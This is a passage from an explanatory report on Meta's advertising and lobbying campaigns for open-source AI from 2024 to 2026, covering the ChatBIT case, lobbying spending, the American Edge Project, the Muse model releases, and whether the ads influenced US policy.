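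Meta's ads gave little indication that the argument was about future systems. In early 2024 Zuckerberg had said that Meta aimed to build general intelligence and "open source it responsibly". GZERO Media's *Why Meta opened up* reported that critics had serious concerns about this plan, which they raised months before the first confirmed ad. Knowing about a spellchecker for radiologists does little to help a policymaker judge whether Meta should release a system that matches people in every field.

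One of Zuckerberg's critics makes a better safety argument for openness. Responding to an essay Zuckerberg published in August 2026, Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, called him "annoyingly out of touch on his best day" but agreed that open-source AI is important, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Lane's reason was that AI can now help people break into voting systems and benefits infrastructure, so defenders need shared access to it as well. His argument doesn't require anyone to read Llama's code, but it does depend on whether defenders can use a new model to fix security holes faster than attackers can use it to find them. That will vary with how well-staffed the defenders are.

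### American leadership

Meta made its fullest case for open models as an American asset in Nick Clegg's post of November 2024. Clegg expected the world to settle on a common open standard for AI, as it had with Linux and Android, Google's operating system for phones. This would happen "whether the United States engages or not", and the standard would become part of other countries' infrastructure, manufacturing and finance. China was investing heavily in open models. Clegg argued that if American companies held back, the world would build on somebody else's models.

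The Llama-based tool Reuters had reported on a few days earlier was ChatBIT, which researchers linked to China's military had built to process intelligence and help with operational decisions. Meyer (2024), in *Meta's military push is as much about the battle for open-source AI*, pointed out that this resembled what Meta was now offering American defence contractors, except that the Chinese researchers had no permission. Meta's ban on military use had not stopped them. Michael McCaul, the Republican who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said the case showed the need for export controls on American AI. He was responding to the Reuters report, weeks before the first confirmed ad.

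Meta replied that one outdated American model was irrelevant when China was investing more than $1 trillion to overtake the United States and Chinese companies were releasing open models just as fast. Meyer also doubted that ChatBIT mattered much. It used a year-old, 13-billion-parameter version of Llama, the reported performance figures were vague, and it was unclear whether anyone was using it.

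ChatBIT is thus good evidence that Meta cannot control who benefits from a released model, but not that Llama strengthened China's army. Meta's defence is also hard to reconcile with Clegg's post. If Chinese companies were already releasing open models as quickly as American companies, restricting Llama would have denied China little, as Meta said, but Meta's releases also could not guarantee that the common standard would be American.

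In December 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Raschka put the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind the leading closed models, twice as far behind as Kimi. Meta's commitment to openness had also wavered. Fortune reported in August that Meta had mixed open and proprietary releases over the previous year. Meta returned to publishing weights that month. Axios' *Meta to open source versions of its next AI models* (2026) described Meta's approach as a hedge, open enough to attract developers but closed where its biggest models might give it an edge.

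In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees warned that American companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, were adopting Chinese open-weight models, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). They called this a security risk that would take years to undo. They wanted to keep the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models as an alternative.

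The chairs' report, which was not a response to Meta's ads, supports the premise of Clegg's argument that businesses build on whatever good open model they can get, and that it matters to Washington where the model comes from. It also shows a weakness in the ads, which treated open source AI and American leadership as if one brought the other. The companies in the report chose Chinese models because they were cheap, effective and easy to customise. WriteSea's founder also gave cost as one reason for choosing Llama.

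## How did the ads fit Meta's wider effort to shape AI policy?

Meta spent $24.4 million on federal lobbying in 2024, a company record, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta, TikTok Fuel Advocacy As Lobbies Eye New Tax, Trade Fights* (2025). The newsletter ads probably cost far less. Lobbyists could also name a bill and tell a congressional office how Meta wanted it changed, which the ads never did.

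### Lobbying on AI and on everything else

In the first quarter of 2024, while NTIA was taking comments on open models, Meta had 30 lobbyists registered to work on AI. Half were its own employees and half worked for outside firms, according to Transformer's *Meet Meta's AI lobbying army*. A year earlier, Meta had no outside lobbyists on AI. The new outside lobbyists included Rick Dearborn, who had been deputy chief of staff to President Trump, and two people who had worked for Chuck Schumer, who was leading the Senate's efforts to regulate AI.

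Meta spent $7.64 million on lobbying that quarter, across all subjects. It paid $315,000 to outside firms that worked on AI, often among other issues, and $631,250 to firms that didn't. The remaining $6.69 million went to its in-house operation. Companies don't have to divide their spending by issue, so Transformer could only estimate that a "substantial fraction" of the in-house money was for AI. Meta wrote in a reply published on Senator Elizabeth Warren's website that it does not decide in advance how much time to spend on each issue. Its spending on AI lobbying that quarter could have been a few hundred thousand dollars or several million.

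How much of that concerned open models is even less clear. The AI bills that Transformer found in Meta's disclosures dealt with labelling AI content, deceptive uses of AI, and whether Section 230, the law that protects websites from liability for what their users post, should cover AI. None of these subjects involves limits on releasing model weights. Meta also disclosed "continued conversations on artificial intelligence", a description too vague to show whether they covered open models.

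OpenAI spent $340,000 on lobbying in the same quarter and Anthropic spent $100,000, but comparing those sums with Meta's total is misleading because Meta also lobbied on many issues besides AI. *Meta Spends Record Lobbying Sum Amid TikTok Ban Debate* (Moore, 2025) puts the 2024 record in the context of bills on content moderation and the fight over banning TikTok, Meta's rival. Meta also lobbied on children's online privacy. The number of registered AI lobbyists is a fairer comparison. OpenAI had 11, Alphabet, Google's parent company, had 23, and Microsoft had 68, more than twice as many as Meta.

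The later totals are no better as a guide to Meta's AI policy effort. Built In's *Meta Is Spending Millions to Bend America’s AI Policy to Its Will* cites figures from the campaign group Issue One showing that Meta spent nearly $14 million in the first half of 2025. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that it spent $5.9 million in the third quarter of 2026, the most of any big technology company. That is slightly less than its quarterly average in 2024, although AI had become a much bigger issue in Washington by then.

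Meta also says it plans to support state candidates who share its policy priorities. Its political engagement page lists two new organisations for this purpose, one for California and one called the American Technology Excellence Project.

### Ads from other groups

The American Edge Project, an advocacy group in Virginia, ran its first ad in 2020 and in its early years opposed antitrust bills aimed at large technology companies. In 2024 it turned to AI. From February to June it spent between $150,000 and $190,000 on more than 150 Facebook ads, which Transformer found in Meta's Ad Library. Between 6 and 7.5 million people saw them.

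American Edge argued that regulating AI would hurt small businesses and let China overtake the United States. It asked readers to write to their representatives against "anti-innovation legislation", without saying which legislation it meant. It had earlier used concern for small businesses and fear of China to oppose antitrust enforcement, according to Campaign for Accountability's *How Facebook-Funded American Edge Project Spends its Millions* (2022). It had also sponsored Politico and Axios newsletters before Meta's open source messages appeared there. Meta's own ads also featured small businesses, but they were cheerful, whereas American Edge used lines such as "URGENT ALERT".

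American Edge took up open models directly in December 2024, while Meta's messages were running in Playbook. In an issue brief, the American Edge Project (2024) called China's open-source AI strategy a threat to American leadership and compared answers from Llama 3.1 and Qwen2, a Chinese model, to show how Chinese models censor. It advised Washington to avoid "unilateral restrictions on exporting and access to U.S. AI systems", according to Fox News' *China has more info on Americans than the US government does*. Those restrictions would presumably have included a limit on releasing Llama's weights.

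Axios' *New ad on the AI race* (2025) reports that the group spent a seven-figure sum in May 2025 on an ad for cable television, streaming and social media. The ad warned that the country that dominates "both open- and closed-source artificial intelligence will define the future". This is the closest thing to a Meta-linked television campaign for open-source AI. But it ran after the period when Meta's campaign supposedly took place, and it gave equal weight to closed models.

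Whether the ad can be called Meta's depends on who paid for it. Facebook confirmed in 2020 that it was contributing to American Edge. A person who worked with the group later told CNBC that Facebook had given all $4 million of the group's first-year income and $34 million the year after, according to a copy of the report on Newsio. The group's tax returns show the sums but not the donors, and Meta declined to comment, so the usual figure of $38 million depends on one unnamed insider. It is still believable, because each sum was a single donation and Facebook had confirmed that it was giving.

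There is no such account of the money that came in after October 2021. American Edge took in almost $130 million more over the next four financial years, according to the tax filings collected in Grantable's *American Edge*. That includes $24.1 million in the year of the Facebook ads and $26.1 million in the year of the television ad. In 2022 the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog, suggested that Facebook might be the group's only funder, but nobody has proved it. Meta lists American Edge among the organisations it worked with in 2025, without giving an amount, and says that working with a group does not mean endorsing its positions.

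The Open Source AI Foundation is easier to separate from Meta. In February 2025 it launched its own $10 million campaign to persuade lawmakers that civilian agencies should replace closed AI systems with open source ones. Its leader was Brittany Kaiser, a whistleblower from Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that misused Facebook users' data. When Axios asked whether technology giants were backing the foundation, she answered "Not currently" and said some of the five largest had expressed interest. She did not say which, and her answer doesn't rule out later backing.

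The foundation's demand would have taken government customers away from OpenAI and Anthropic, which would have suited Meta. But one of the campaign's supporters, the software executive Joe Merrill, wanted the public to be able to examine how a model was trained as well as the model itself. Meta keeps Llama's training data private, so it would have struggled to meet that standard.

### From Llama to Muse

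In November 2024, the month of the first confirmed ad, Clegg argued that open models would make public services more efficient. The federal government formally took up the offer in September 2025, when the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for federal agencies, announced an arrangement to make Llama easier for all of them to use. Agencies could already download Llama for free, so GSA's role was to check that it met federal requirements and save each agency from negotiating separately with Meta. GSA gave much the same reasons as Meta's ads, including low cost, control over data and less reliance on closed providers. It also called Llama "open source" without qualification.

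Meta's next big advertising campaign in Washington promoted data centres. In late 2025 it spent more than $6 million on television ads in state capitals and Washington to argue that data centres create jobs, according to an extract from the New York Times' *Meta Campaigns to Change Opinions on Data Centers*. The ad opened on Altoona, Iowa, a town of 20,000, and moved from a diner to a farm to a high school football field. Papan, a California legislator, worried that towns would commit themselves to the industry and regret it ten years later. Meta was promoting AI through jobs, as it had with WriteSea, but a data centre creates the same local jobs whether it runs open or closed models.

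Meanwhile, Meta was becoming less open. Llama 4 had fallen well behind its competitors, and Meta set out to catch up with new models developed under Alexandr Wang, whom it had hired from the data company Scale AI. In April 2026, Axios reported that Meta planned to release open versions of these models eventually. It first wanted to keep some pieces proprietary and make sure the models added no new safety risks. Wang had also indicated that some of the largest models would stay closed.

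Meta then released the first of them, Muse Spark, as a closed model. A start-up like Zauron Labs therefore could not have installed it on a hospital's own computers, as it could with Llama.

In July, Meta began a new campaign called "The future is for everyone". 24matins' *L'IA de Meta fait rêver dans les slogans, moins dans les preuves* (2026) reports that a spokesperson described the first ad as part of a wider effort to offer a counter-narrative about AI. The ad shows concerts, snowboarding and laughing children, and its narrator says, "we're betting on people, and we like those odds." AdNews' *Meta's 'The future is for everyone'* (2026) identifies the music as David Bowie's "Five Years", a song about the end of the world and an odd choice for an optimistic film. Hall's *Meta bets on people in a wildly optimistic AI promo* (2026) reports that Meta ran the film on its own platforms and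 also paid for placements.

The new slogan resembles "available to all, not just the few", but it commits Meta to much less. In Playbook, "available" meant that anyone could download the model. In his post with the July film, Zuckerberg promised to give every person "the tools to reach your full potential", which Meta could do with a closed app.

Critics mostly complained that Meta had avoided the subject of AI. The headline of Bell (2026), *Meta's pro-AI ad campaign is conspicuously light on AI*, sums up the objection. Mara Einstein, a media scholar, told Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Call us whatever the hell you want’*, that Meta showed people having a great time without explaining how AI would affect them. The Playbook ads, by contrast, had shown what somebody was doing with the technology.

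Zuckerberg returned to open models on 10 August with a 6,500-word essay and the release of Muse Glimmer, a group of open-weight models small enough to run on a laptop. Meta trained them by distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the output of a larger one, in this case Muse Spark. Meta also said it planned to open the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model on the market, according to *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026). ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026) reported that Meta gave Glimmer what it called a "permissive" open source licence. If that licence has no user limit and bans no fields of work, it removes the oldest objection to Llama's licence.

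### How far Meta kept to its advertised position

Meta never gave up open weights entirely, and it had told NTIA in 2024 that it would not open every model. Its conduct since then is fairly consistent with that submission but much less consistent with the ads, which left out this caveat. Meta told Playbook's readers that everyone benefits when models are available to all. If that is true, Meta withheld a benefit from them by keeping Muse Spark closed.

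Axios reported safety as one reason for holding models back, which is reasonable and much the same as the senators' argument in 2023. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much safety mattered compared with the competitive edge that Axios suspected Meta of protecting.

In the August essay, Zuckerberg justified openness mainly by the distribution of power. If a few people, companies or governments controlled superintelligence, he wrote, everyone else would do worse. He contrasted Meta with "most other labs", which he said build AI mainly for companies and governments. He also made Clegg's argument about China, saying he wanted American open models to be the best in the world. Nolan suggests other motives, such as regaining momentum after several disappointing models and reassuring investors. A company with the second- or third-best model has more to gain from giving it away than the leader does,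 so in August, as in 2024, Meta's stated principle and its business interest both favored openness.

Zuckerberg asked for more than Meta had in its ads. He wanted faster construction of energy supplies and infrastructure, and no restrictions on foreign open models. He also asked the authorities to reconsider their opposition to distillation. The Trump administration had promised to stop Chinese companies from using it to copy American models. Meta could already distil its own Muse Spark without permission, so a general right to "learn from anything you can observe" would matter more to a company that wanted to learn from a competitor's model, and Meta was behind its competitors.

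### Whether the ads had any influence

NTIA advised against restricting open models in July 2024, and the earliest confirmed ad ran in November, so the ads cannot explain that decision. An ad from the spring of 2024 could have influenced it, but none has turned up. American Edge did run Facebook ads during the inquiry, but they were about AI regulation in general, and American Edge used them to ask people to write to Congress rather than to NTIA. Meta's own submission is a more likely influence, since it addressed the agency's questions in detail and NTIA adopted the marginal-risk approach that Meta, among others, had asked for.

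The ads could in principle have influenced later policy. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open-weight models, and GSA cited the plan when it announced the Llama arrangement. But there are several other explanations. JD Vance had spoken in favour of open-source AI before the first confirmed ad. Chinese companies were releasing strong open models, which gave the US government a separate reason to want American ones. Zuckerberg met Trump at Mar-a-Lago in the same week as the January ads and could have made the case in person. GSA could also have taken the phrase "open source" from almost anything Meta had published since 2023.

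The effect of American Edge's larger antitrust campaign is also hard to isolate. The group spent over $5 million on television and digital ads in 2021 and over $10 million on television in 2022. Almost none of the bills it opposed reached a full vote in the House or Senate, but the technology companies and their trade associations were fighting the same bills at the same time, and nobody has separated the effect of the ads from the effect of those other efforts.

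Measuring the effect of Meta's messages would have taken an experiment. Politico could have shown them to a random half of Playbook's subscribers, shown the other half a different sponsor's messages, and later asked both groups what they thought of open models. Documents would be weaker evidence but still useful, such as an email in which an official mentions the ads or a draft policy that repeats their wording. No such survey or document has come to light. Meta probably wanted most of all for officials to leave the rules alone, and even a good survey might have missed that effect, because when officials never propose a restriction, there is no record of who dissuaded them.
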